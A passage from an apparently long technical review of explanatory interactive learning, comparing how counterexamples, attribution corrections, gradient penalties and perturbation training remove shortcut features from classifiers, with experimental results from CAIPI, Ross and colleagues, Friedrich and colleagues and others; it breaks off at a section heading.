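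Teso and Kersting list three ways to alter a component: give it a random value, switch it to an alternative value, or copy its value from another training example of the same class. The last option can fail on the problem CAIPI is meant to solve. If a coloured patch encodes the class, every image of that class has the same patch, so copying it from another image changes nothing.

### Why the copies push a weight towards zero

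The effect is easiest to see in a linear support vector machine (SVM). In its standard form, training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every positive example a score of at least 1 and every negative example a score of at most −1. Suppose a post labelled Christianity, the positive class, contains only "church" and "13", each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the score has no constant term. The two weights must add up to at least 1, so the smallest are 0.5 and 0.5. If CAIPI then adds a copy of the post without "13", "church" must give that copy a score of at least 1 alone, and the smallest weights become 1 for "church" and 0 for "13".

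Teso and Kersting give the general argument. Take two copies that differ only in feature j, with values a and a′, and suppose that both score exactly 1. Subtracting one score from the other leaves

wⱼ(a − a′) = 0

and since a and a′ differ, wⱼ must be 0. Copies that score more than 1 impose no such equation, so in practice the counterexamples only approximate the constraint that wⱼ is 0.

CAIPI's corrected copies can leave a model relying on irrelevant features when those features can substitute for each other. Suppose a post contains "church", "Posting" and "Host", the SVM initially gives each a weight of 1/3, and the person marks both header words as irrelevant. CAIPI makes one kind of copy without "Posting" and another without "Host". The smallest weights that satisfy them are 2/3 for "church" and 1/3 for each header word, because every copy still contains one header word that can help.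 A copy without either header word would have given weights of 1, 0 and 0. So it may be better to alter all the marked features together, at least when they could substitute for one another.

### Tests with a planted shortcut

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. As in Ross and colleagues' digit experiment, they put a patch in a randomly chosen corner of every picture, and its shade revealed the class only in training. The patches here were four by four pixels. The correction consisted of copies with randomised patches. For comparison, they also trained the network with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, which directly discourages it from responding to the patch.

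| | No corrections | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 5 | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 97.8% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| Test accuracy | 48.2% | 82.1% | 85.1% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

One copy per picture removes most of the damage, but five are needed to beat the gradient penalty, and then only by half a point. Five copies also make the training set six times as large. Extra copies may help partly because the original pictures stay in the training set with their informative patches. If the random shades are drawn evenly from the ten class shades, the patch still matches the class in 55% of the training pictures with one copy and 25% with five, compared with 10% by chance.

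This experiment tested the copies outside the interactive loop, with no queries from the model and no LIME explanations. Instead, a program randomised the patch in copies of every training picture. The rise from 48% to 82% therefore shows the effect of applying a correction to the whole training set. The experiment did not test how many corrected examples a person would need to supply.

### Steering between two rules

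The two-rule colour images do test the loop. Each image has 300 yes-or-no features, one for whether each pair of pixels matches. Six of these features compare two corners, and three compare two of the middle pixels in the top row. The experimenters chose one of the two rules as the right one. At each turn, LIME listed four pixels if the corner rule was right and three if the top-row rule was, and a program marked every listed pixel that the right rule doesn't use. The system then recoloured each marked pixel in every other colour that fitted the label.

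Suppose the corner rule is right, and LIME lists a middle pixel of the top row in an image of the first class. Recolouring that pixel to match its neighbour produces an image that breaks the top-row rule but still follows the corner rule. No image already in the dataset separates the two rules.

Whether the model makes use of such images depends on how it penalises its weights. The ordinary SVM, called an L2 SVM because it penalises squared weights, tends to spread weight over many features. It struggled to learn either rule cleanly, and the corrections hardly affected it. The classifier that leaned towards the top-row rule without corrections was an L1 SVM, which penalises absolute weights and so uses fewer features. Corrections favouring the corner rule clearly moved it towards that rule, and corrections favouring the top-row rule made it learn that rule faster. Teso and Kersting saw this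 both in the pixels that LIME listed and in the weights, which they split into one part for each rule and a remainder. The check on the weights doesn't depend on LIME being right.

### Newsgroup posts

The third test, which was closer to ordinary text classification, trained a logistic regression to separate posts on atheism from posts on Christianity, with uncertainty sampling selecting the posts to label. Teso and Kersting first removed the headers and footers, which eliminated shortcuts such as "Posting". They used automatic feature selection to declare about a fifth of the words relevant, and a program marked any other word that LIME listed as irrelevant. They then adapted the contrast examples that Zaidan and colleagues had used for highlighted film reviews, rather than using plain copies.

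With corrections, LIME's explanations agreed better with the list of relevant words throughout training, on both the queried posts and the test posts. For this test, the published paper makes a claim only about explanations and leaves prediction accuracy to the longer 2018 version. The relevant words were chosen by feature selection, which picks words that predict the label, and a person might not accept those words as reasons.

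In all three experiments, a program simulated the corrections, which were always correct and covered every irrelevant feature that an explanation listed. The human participants only filled in a questionnaire about trust. Teso and Kersting acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or wrong, and suggest giving the counterexamples less weight in that case.

### Corrections that set a value

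CAIPI lets a person say that a feature should not matter, but not how much it should. Michiels and colleagues let her replace an attribution with any number she thinks is right. They start from occlusion, which replaces feature i with its background value bᵢ. If the correct output for x is y and the correct attribution is Rᵢ*, then the output on the altered input must be

f(x with bᵢ in place of xᵢ) = y − Rᵢ*

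so the system adds the altered input to the training data with y − Rᵢ* as its target. CAIPI's counterexample is the special case in which Rᵢ* is 0.

A model with one feature shows the difference. Suppose the true relationship is y = 2x and the person is looking at x = 3, where y = 6. With a background value of 1, the correct attribution is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, so the system adds the point (1, 6 − 4) = (1, 2), which lies on the true line. If she declares the feature irrelevant instead, the system adds (1, 6), and the line through (1, 6) and (3, 6) is flat. Adding another true point, (5, 10), gives a least-squares slope of 1 across the three points, half the true slope.

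In a linear model with several features, one fully corrected example is enough to recover all the coefficients and the constant. Michiels and colleagues tested this with five random coefficients. One corrected example provides its own target plus five altered copies, which gives six equations for the five coefficients and the constant. The error fell to zero after a single example. This is not very surprising, because dividing each correct attribution by xᵢ − bᵢ gives the corresponding coefficient, so the simulated expert had in effect supplied the coefficients.

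CAIPI's error in the same test was too large to fit on the graph, but the setup made a poor result likely. None of the five features was designed to be irrelevant, so Michiels and colleagues had CAIPI treat the least important feature of each example as irrelevant. This pushed a coefficient towards zero when it should have kept its value. Teso and Kersting designed CAIPI for features that really are irrelevant, and for those the two methods add the same point. The test still shows what happens if a person marks a feature as irrelevant because it matters only a little.

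A comparison using logistic models was fairer. With outputs of 0 or 1, an occlusion attribution is 0 if replacing the feature leaves the class unchanged, and 1 or −1 if it flips the class. CAIPI received only the features whose attribution really was 0, while the new method also received those with nonzero attributions. The new method learned faster than both CAIPI and training on labels alone. Michiels and colleagues suggest that the additional examples help because their class changes, which helps the model locate the boundary between the classes.

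They then tested the method on predicting house prices in the Boston Housing data. Nobody knows the correct attributions for real prices, so they used a model in place of a human expert. They trained a boosted forest of ten trees on the complete dataset, then trained a second forest of the same kind, using the first forest's predictions as labels and its attributions as corrections. According to the paper, correcting the attributions more than doubled the sample efficiency relative to CAIPI, which did worse than using labels alone.

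### Why SHAP corrections did worse than occlusion

Corrections to SHAP values also beat plain labels on the housing data, but they helped less than corrections to occlusion values. The ranking was the same in the logistic test. An occlusion value determines the model's output on one altered input, while a Shapley value determines only an average over many inputs. With M features there are 2ᴹ combinations of present and absent features, but the M attributions and the label y provide only M + 1 equations. To supply the missing equations, Michiels and colleagues assume that each feature contributes the same amount whichever others are present. The target for an altered input is then y minus the attributions of all the features it lacks.

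That assumption fails when features interact, as the "not bad" model shows. It scores the full text 0.8. Suppose an expert supplies perfectly correct attributions of each kind:

| Added text | True score | Target from occlusion values (0.7 and 0.4) | Target from SHAP values (0.3 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |

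The occlusion targets are right, but both SHAP targets are off by 0.4, even though the expert made no mistake. Another way of turning SHAP values into examples might do better, and Michiels and colleagues leave that possibility open.

### Women and children first

In their last experiment, on survival aboard the Titanic, Michiels and colleagues drew the corrections from people's general knowledge. The features were a passenger's class, sex, age and number of siblings aboard, and the background was a 28-year-old man in second class without siblings. They turned the phrase "women and children first" into a procedure for setting occlusion attributions. If a woman survived, for instance, an attribution of 1 for her sex would add a training example of a man who died and had the same class, age and number of siblings.

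These rough corrections made the model learn faster than labels alone, and faster than CAIPI, which could use the phrase only to declare features irrelevant. This advantage seems natural, because someone who knows the phrase knows which features matter but has no particular reason to think the others don't. Still, Michiels and colleagues applied a rule they had written themselves, and no outside expert looked at an explanation. They note that setting attributions may take longer than labelling more examples, but they did not measure the time.

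### Advice for or against a feature

*LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) lets a person mark a feature in an explanation as a sign for or against a class, without giving a number. The system then collects or generates other examples that contain the feature, gives them the label the person indicated, and adds them to the training set, with more weight on those that resemble the original. CAIPI, by contrast, keeps the label and changes the feature.

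This method lets a person point out evidence against a wrong prediction, whereas CAIPI only collects a new label. Suppose a classifier mistakes a skier for a skateboarder, and LIME highlights the helmet. A helmet is a reasonable sign of skateboarding, so marking it as irrelevant wouldn't help. The person can instead mark the skis as evidence against skateboarding. The system then retrieves the 50 images with the most similar patches and labels them all "not skateboarding". Nobody checks these labels, so some may be wrong.

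Lee and colleagues tested this on 20 kinds of object in ordinary photographs, with no planted shortcuts. Each classifier was a logistic regression on features from a larger pretrained network, and began with one positive and one negative image. It then received two more labelled images, either alone or with advice. A program generated the advice from the known outlines of the objects. Averaged over 100 runs per object, accuracy started at 66.8% and rose by 8.2 points with the labels alone and by 9.3 points with both labels and advice. Adding advice gave the larger gain for 16 of the 20 objects. The difference was largest for motorcycles, where accuracy rose by 16.0 points with advice and 9.4 without it.

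The advantage disappeared when the classifiers began with ten images. Labels alone then added 0.9 points, and labels with advice added 0.6. Lee and colleagues think that a better-trained model has fewer accidental patterns left to correct, or that it uses helpful information in the background and loses it when advice directs it to the object. The setup may also slightly overstate the method's benefit, because they tuned the number and weight of the retrieved images on 800 labelled images per object, which someone starting with two labels would not have.

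They also tested the method with real users on a public website that recommends computer science papers. Each recommended paper came with four terms that explained it, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a term created one artificial paper, the average of the 100 papers in which the term was most prominent. Twenty-one people each built one feed with this feature and one by rating papers only. All 21 felt more in control with the terms, and 17 trusted that system more. But when they rated the recommendations without knowing which system had produced them, the quality did not differ significantly, and the small differences favoured the feeds built by rating papers only.

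Results from the logs of 30 other users' feeds were more encouraging. Two rated papers plus the users' term ratings gave about the same ranking quality as five rated papers alone. However, each feed had 4.4 rated terms on average, so this took at least as much feedback in total.

Another problem appeared on the website only after many rounds. A user who approves the term "fairness" gets more papers about fairness, and the explanations of those papers list "fairness" again, so the user soon has few new terms to react to. Lee and colleagues responded by picking the displayed terms partly at random. Users then keep seeing new terms, but the explanation no longer lists the most important ones.

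### Reasons the model has missed

An explanation can also be wrong because it leaves out a reason. In *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*, Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid (2022) note that CAIPI cannot add the missing reason. They also suspect that CAIPI seldom corrects explanations, because it does so only when the prediction is right, and active learning picks examples that the model often misclassifies.

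The SemanticPush method works with topics instead of single words. A topic is a group of words that tend to occur together, such as "oil", "price" and "percent". A standard statistical model called latent Dirichlet allocation finds the topics in a collection and describes each document as a mixture of them. The model can also generate a new document, in the form of a plausible bag of words, from any mixture. A correction changes the mixture, and the system generates training documents from the new mixture.

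One Reuters article reports the sale of a company called Forrest Gold. The classifier labeled it "gold", but the correct label is "acquisition". For the acquisition class, the correction raises the share of the topic on mergers, removes the topic on assets and deposits, and adds a topic on key figures, which the explanation had left out. The system then generates documents from this mixture of topics and labels them "acquisition". It also generates documents for the gold class from a different mixture, so that the model learns to distinguish the two classes.

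Kiefer and colleagues compared SemanticPush with CAIPI and with plain active learning on short news items in four classes and on Reuters articles in ten. Each run started from 1% of the documents and lasted 200 rounds, with ten generated documents per round. With XGBoost, SemanticPush gave the best predictions on both collections and reached about 90% of its final F1 within 50 rounds. With an SVM, it led only in the early rounds. CAIPI did not consistently beat plain active learning. It did better when Kiefer and colleagues extended it to wrong predictions, which supports their suspicion that the original version rarely generates examples.

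They also measured how many of the words the simulated expert considered relevant appeared in LIME's explanations. The learner in these results is XGBoost.

| Dataset | Plain active learning | CAIPI | Extended CAIPI | SemanticPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 69.0% | 68.3% | 68.5% | 71.1% |
| Reuters | 74.1% | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.8% |

The expert was a logistic regression trained on all the available documents, so every correction drew on thousands of labels that the learner had not seen. That probably accounts for part of the early lead over plain active learning. It doesn't explain the lead over CAIPI, whose simulated expert was more accurate, with an F1 of 0.85 against 0.74 on the news items. SemanticPush may have stalled with the SVM because, once the learner was about as good as the expert, some of the corrections were wrong.

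### Corrections without a planted shortcut

Medical images gave CAIPI a harder test than the corner patches, because nobody had planted a fault for it to repair. Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022), in *CAIPI in Practice*, trained a small network to tell chest scans from abdomen scans, and another to tell pullovers from T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST. Each began with 100 labelled images and asked about 100 more. The counterexamples kept only the part of the image that mattered, and the system resized, rotated and moved that part within an empty frame. In some runs, the system also made counterexamples when the prediction was wrong. These are the highest test accuracies that each run reached:

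| Data and corrected cases | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans, right predictions only | 96.0% | 95.4% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| Scans, wrong predictions too | 96.8% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| Clothing, right predictions only | 95.6% | 94.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Clothing, wrong predictions too | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 94.1% |

Adding more counterexamples made no clear difference, and neither did correcting wrong predictions. With c = 0 the system makes no counterexamples, so the two rows for each dataset should agree in that column. They differ by 0.8 points for the scans and 1.3 for the clothing, which suggests how much the results vary by chance. Few of the other differences are larger.

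The overlap between LIME's explanations and the regions that Slany and colleagues had marked showed no trend either. For the scans, it stayed between 40% and 45% in every run except one, where it was 39.6%. This measure had its own flaw. LIME often highlighted everything except the marked region, and such an explanation scores zero even though a person could read it as a perfect outline.

Slany and colleagues offer two reasons why the corrections did not improve accuracy. First, active learning without corrections already did so well that there was little left to improve. With 200 labelled images, it matched the same network trained on 14,000 scans or 9,800 pictures of clothing, so choosing which images to label, rather than correcting explanations, reduced the number of labels needed. Second, the counterexamples were unlike the test images, in which the chest or shirt sits near the middle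 of the frame. Slany and colleagues also built an interface for doctors to correct explanations, but left testing it with users to later work.

### When a counterexample helps

Slany's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), studies how counterexamples affect a model in general. In a formal analysis of random forests, he finds that counterexamples make the boundary between classes more likely to change, but not always for the better. He proposes a filter that first checks whether the queried example is typical of the data, and makes no counterexamples from outliers. In a simulation, the filter distinguished helpful counterexamples from unhelpful ones.

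The thesis also replaces random edits with generative models to make the copies look more like real data. It reports that this improves image classification and extends CAIPI to tabular data. A variant called FairCAIPI uses the CAIPI loop to reduce measured bias in a classifier.

Slany also describes a weakness he calls catastrophic feedback forgetting, in which the person's corrections carry too little weight in the training data to affect the refitted model. Five counterexamples among 10,000 ordinary examples make up 0.05% of the training set, compared with 83% in Teso and Kersting's clothing test, which used five copies per picture as counterexamples. Slany's remedy, HyXIML, combines the model's predictions with conclusions from probabilistic logic, so that feedback can still affect the output when the model has not learned from it. Giving the counterexamples more weight in training would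 be simpler, but it would also amplify any mistakes in them, so Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to corrections that may be wrong.

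## Penalising wrong reasons during training

A system can penalise a model for relying on features a person has marked as irrelevant by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises, instead of adding counterexamples to the training set.

LIME and SHAP are hard to use in a loss function. Training updates the model thousands of times, and each update makes the earlier explanations out of date, so the system would need new ones for every example it trains on. Ross and colleagues timed LIME at 1.54 seconds per MNIST image on a laptop. At that speed, one pass through the 60,000 training images would take nearly 26 hours, and training needs many passes. The system would also have to trace thousands of queries back through the network to work out how each weight affects the explanation. Sampling noise in the explanations would also make the loss noisy.

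### Input gradients

Ross and colleagues used input gradients instead. The input gradient is the list of derivatives of the model's output with respect to each input feature, so it gives the rate at which the output would change if that feature changed very slightly. For a linear model, these rates are the weights. The method works only for differentiable models such as neural networks, which rules out random forests, and it needs access to the model's internals. In exchange, an explanation costs about as much as one prediction. The same MNIST image took 0.000045 seconds, or under three seconds for the whole training set. (Ross and colleagues offer these timings only as a rough guide, since they didn't optimise the code.)

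On the newsgroup posts, the gradients highlighted all the words that LIME did, with similar weights. They also highlighted other words, including some that were not in the post but would have changed the prediction if added. In very long posts, LIME missed many words that had large gradients, perhaps because its random copies may never remove some of the words. On the combined flower and tumour data, the gradients showed that the network relied on the flower measurements, whereas LIME had listed a single tumour feature. On the digits, LIME was better at showing that the main body of the digit mattered, because it removes whole patches, while a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to single pixels.

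### The loss term by term

The "right for the right reasons" loss is

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where n runs over the examples, k over the classes and d over the features.

- The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Here yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for class k. The term is small when the correct class gets a high probability.
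- The second term penalises wrong reasons. Aₙ_d is 1 if a person has marked feature d as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise, so only marked features count.
- The third term penalises large weights θᵢ, which keeps the model smooth.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two penalties matter.

A logistic regression that sorts posts by two words might add 2 to the log-odds of Christianity for "church" and 2 for "13". A post with both words then has log-odds of 4, so the probability of Christianity is 0.982 and the cross-entropy is 0.018. With two classes, the derivative in the second term is w(1 − 2p), where w is the word's weight and p the probability. For "13" that is 2 × (1 − 1.964) ≈ −1.93, and its square is 3.7. If "church" had a weight of 4 and "13" a weight of 0, the prediction for this post would be the same but the penalty would be zero.

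The formula also suggests why the loss uses log probabilities, which Ross and colleagues found worked best. The derivative of the plain probability is w · p(1 − p), only 0.035 here, because the model is so confident that a small change in the input barely changes the probability. A penalty on this derivative would be weakest on confident predictions, which a model that has learned a shortcut tends to make.

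The penalty only shrinks gradients for marked features and does not directly raise the weight of "church". That weight rises because the cross-entropy gets worse when "13" loses its weight, and training compensates by giving more weight to another feature. If the post also contains "Posting" and nobody has marked it, training can just as well raise the weight of "Posting" instead. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant features but decided against it, because such gradients should be small when an input is far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

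The usual way to choose λ₁ is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-back data, but if those data contain the shortcut, this favours a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. In their test, a value off by a factor of ten did little harm, but a far larger value reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

### Results on planted shortcuts

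When Ross and colleagues marked the grey square as irrelevant in every training image of a digit, test accuracy rose from 55% to 96%, the same as the network achieved on ordinary MNIST. They also marked the flower measurements as irrelevant, and the resulting network was almost equally accurate whether or not the test data included them.

The penalty could also determine which of the two rules the network learned from the colour images. When annotations marked the corner pixels as irrelevant, the network learned the top-row rule, which it had never learned by itself. This took roughly 1,000 annotated images (5% of the data), but only 50 (0.2%) if every training batch included some of them. At intermediate settings, the network learned a mixture of both rules.

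Masks also reduced the number of labels needed. When every pixel except the corners was marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. That mask nearly reveals the rule, since it leaves only four of the 25 pixels. Marking only the corners as irrelevant reduced accuracy until the dataset was fairly large, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

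When nobody can say which features are wrong, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models. After each one, the system marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant and trains the next model to avoid them. An expert then picks the model with the best reasons. On the digits, the second model recovered normal accuracy, although some later models relied on the squares again.

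No person corrected an explanation in any of these tests. The masks followed from how the researchers had built the data.

### Diseased leaves and the jelly beneath them

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the penalty to a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to the data. They photographed small discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. The 2,410 samples (504 healthy and 1,906 infected) included repeated images of the same disc, taken on up to five days. They kept all images of a disc together in either the training set or the test set. Each sample had an ordinary colour image and a hyperspectral one, which records many wavelengths from 380 to 1,010 nanometres.

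The hyperspectral network reached a balanced accuracy of 99%, which seemed suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The team explained its predictions with Grad-CAM, which combines the outputs of a network's last convolutional layer into a coarse heat map of the image. For infected leaves, the network relied on the agar, the nutrient jelly under the leaf. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, so it indicated infection in these samples, but it would be useless in a field, where plants don't sit on agar.

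A plant physiologist examined the explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. Schramowski and colleagues simulated the rest of the interaction, using a mask for each sample that marked everything outside the leaf. They then retrained the network with Ross and colleagues' loss, but penalised gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the input pixels.

| Hyperspectral test images | Labels only | With penalty |
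|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The first row shows how much accuracy the network lost by giving up a shortcut that still works in the test set. The last row is the most striking, since guessing would achieve 50%. But the penalised network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, so it may still have used the agar somewhat. Some of that loss could also come from the artificial images, which look unlike anything in training.

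The penalty worked less well on the colour-image network. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no value of λ₁ between 0.1 and 1,000 made the network ignore the background in every run. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary colours, which carry less information about the leaf tissue, so the network had less to use in place of the background.

The evidence from explanations is partly circular, because the team chose λ₁ by looking at the same kind of heat map that the penalty had altered. The tests with a replaced background are stronger evidence because they measure what the network does.

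### Six methods compared

Later methods keep the penalty but compute it from a different kind of explanation. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) describe all such systems in four steps: select an example, explain the prediction, obtain feedback and revise the model. They compared six methods that differ mainly in how they explain the prediction and revise the model.

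Three of the six methods penalise input gradients, Grad-CAM maps and influence functions, respectively. Influence functions estimate how training examples affect a prediction, and they require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. A fourth method penalises contextual decomposition, which estimates how much a chosen group of features contributes to the output. The fifth, HINT, rewards Grad-CAM maps that highlight the right region. The sixth is Teso and Kersting's counterexamples. Each method received a correct mask for every training image.

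The table gives averages over five runs on images of digits and clothing with planted squares. The last two columns show how strongly explanations of the networks trained on digits still highlighted the square.

| Method | Digits, test accuracy | Clothing, test accuracy | Square, by input gradients | Square, by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 23.1% | 59.8% |
| Input gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 32.1% |
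| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 11.9% | 33.3% |
| Influence function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 2.0% | 37.7% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 97.1% | 76.7% | 15.0% | 37.9% |
| Grad-CAM reward (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 11.9% | 53.8% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 7.3% | 36.9% |

The original gradient penalty did at least as well as most of its successors. On both datasets, a network trained with it matched one trained on images without squares, which scored 98.8% and 89.1%. The reward did not improve results on the clothing images, probably because a network can highlight the shirt and still use the square.

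The explainers also disagree in the second row. According to input gradients, the penalised network ignored the square, while LIME still gave it 32%. Each penalty lowers the score of the explainer it uses, so a zero from that explainer is weak evidence that the network ignored the square. Here the accuracy supports the gradients, since the squares were uninformative in the test images and the network did as well as one trained without squares. LIME's 32% may largely be an artefact, and it would help to check how much LIME attributes to the same corner in the network trained without squares.

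In a set of skin lesion photographs, coloured patches appear beside some of the benign lesions. Accuracy could not show whether the methods stopped the network from relying on these patches, and none of them improved on the uncorrected network's 88.4%. The input gradient penalty halved the patches' score when measured with input gradients, from 33% to 17%, but only lowered it from 64% to 59% when measured with LIME. Friedrich and colleagues regard the lower scores as proof that the methods work. That conclusion is too strong, because the largest reductions tend to appear in scores from the explainer used in training. After the penalty, explanations also highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, another shortcut that the team had not known about. Removing one wrong reason can therefore leave the model with another, although a person could mark the corners next.

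Friedrich and colleagues also varied the feedback. These are the changes in accuracy on the digits, in percentage points:

| Method | Correct masks | Incomplete masks | Arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient penalty | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |
| Influence function penalty | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |

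The contextual decomposition penalty helped about as much with meaningless masks as with correct ones, so the person's knowledge can't explain its gain. Counterexamples suffered most from incomplete masks, because each copy still contained part of the square. They also needed considerably more annotated images than the input gradient penalty, which worked with a few dozen. The input gradient penalty is therefore preferable when a person's time is scarce, provided the model is differentiable.

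### When a small gradient hides a shortcut

A gradient of zero means that a tiny change in the feature has no effect, but a larger change may still have one. In Ross and colleagues' digits, the grey square had a shade of 255 for a zero, 230 for a one, 205 for a two and so on. A network's output could stay flat around each of these shades and jump halfway between them. Its gradient for the square, and therefore the penalty, would be zero on every training image, yet changing the shade from 255 to 230 would change its answer from a zero to a one.

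The networks in these experiments evidently didn't learn such a staircase, or they would have failed on the random shades. Smoothness prevents it, and Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that the gradient penalty works only if the learned function is very smooth. They analysed a Gaussian process, a type of model whose typical smoothness can be set directly. They proved a lower bound on how much the output changes when an irrelevant feature changes, even if the gradient for that feature is exactly zero at every training point. The bound shrinks only as the function becomes smoother. They saw the same pattern in a small neural network with two inputs. The boundary between classes ran straight past each training point, as the gradient penalty required, but curved in between until they added a strong penalty on the weights.

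Too much smoothing also weakens the model's response to relevant features. A network can lower the gradient penalty by becoming less sensitive to all features.

### Altering the irrelevant features instead

Heo and colleagues' alternative is to train the model to give the right answer however the marked features change. The added loss is

max over ε of ℓ(f(x + ε · m), y), with every component of ε between −κ and κ

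where ℓ is the ordinary loss, m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the rest, and κ limits the size of the change. The model is therefore judged on the worst alteration within that limit. This resembles training on counterexamples, except that counterexamples alter the features at random.

Finding the exact worst-case alteration is usually too hard, so three approximations have been tried. One averages over random noise. Another searches for a bad alteration by taking small steps that increase the loss, which is slow. The third, interval bound propagation, passes the whole range of possible values through the network and computes limits on the output. This guarantees that no alteration in the range does worse than those limits, but the method scales badly to large networks.

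They tested these on three datasets: a harder set of digits, in which the misleading part filled half the image and swapped sides at random; Schramowski and colleagues' leaves with the background replaced; and skin lesions. For each dataset, the table gives the accuracy for the group classified least accurately, such as benign lesions without a patch.

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
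|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst-case search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Random noise did poorly on the digits, and a proof for linear regression suggests why. Suppose one relevant feature predicts the answer with a little error, and D irrelevant features each match the answer exactly in training. Adding random noise to the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of K/(K + D), where K increases with the relevant feature's precision. If K is 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature but 0.10 with 90, because the noise in many features averages out. Half an image contains hundreds of pixels,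 so the noise could average out there too.

The combinations did so well on the digits because the two methods fail differently. The gradient penalty made the network's response to the misleading half tiny, with a typical gradient of 0.0023, but it also weakened the response to the digit. The ratio between the two was 0.26. Interval bounds gave a better ratio, 0.05, but left a gradient of 6.7 on the misleading half. Heo and colleagues report that combining methods beat using either one alone on every dataset, although by worst-group accuracy the search did slightly better on the leaves without the gradient penalty.

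The skin lesion results show that average accuracy can hide a loss in one group. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. A clinic might well prefer the original network, even though it uses the shortcut. Combining the penalty with the worst-case search gave accuracies of 69.6% on these benign lesions and 70.4% on cancers, which is more even but still misses more cancers than training on labels alone.

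### Avoiding wrong reasons and learning right ones

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object to all such penalties. They argue that teaching a model to avoid a wrong reason doesn't teach it the right one, and that the two parts of the loss can pull the weights in opposite directions, so that training stalls or settles on a poor solution. Their method alternates between two steps. The first trains the network on labels as usual. The second adjusts an added layer so that the features extracted from the full image resemble those from a copy showing only the part a person marked as the reason.

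Tao and Shokri trained small networks on drawings of triangles that pointed up or down and of foxes and cats that differed in head shape, then tested them on images showing only the part of the shape that distinguished the classes. Ross and colleagues' penalty beat training on labels alone in 5 of 14 comparisons. With 100 drawings of foxes and cats, half of each, training on labels alone reached 62.3% accuracy, the penalty 60.6% and Tao and Shokri's two-step method 81.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the two-step method, because they tried several learning rates for it but used the same rate for the penalty as for labels alone. The networks also had very little data and no planted shortcut, whereas the penalty was designed to remove a known shortcut.

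Tao and Shokri add that if the shortcut is known, deleting it and training on clean data would be simpler and more effective. In Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark, however, networks trained without the squares did no better than those trained with the input gradient penalty. If a background is deleted, every new image also needs a mask before the model can classify it, while the penalty needs masks only during training.

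## Whether closer agreement with human reasons improves learning

Training a model to agree with human rationales could pay off in four ways:

- Accuracy on similar data: the model makes fewer mistakes on new examples from the same source as its training data.
- Accuracy on shifted data: it makes fewer mistakes where the source differs or a shortcut no longer works.
- Labels needed: it reaches a given accuracy with fewer labelled examples.
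- Agreement itself: its explanations come closer to human rationales, which may help someone who has to check them.

Closer agreement with human reasons doesn't imply more accurate predictions. A pneumonia model that stopped treating asthma as protective would agree better with doctors but predict deaths less accurately on the hospitals' own records.

The experiments with planted shortcuts mostly measured accuracy on shifted data, and their corrections came from a program or a ready-made mask. Human highlights on ordinary text are a harder test, because nobody knows beforehand whether the model relies on any wrong reasons.

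### Agreement without accuracy

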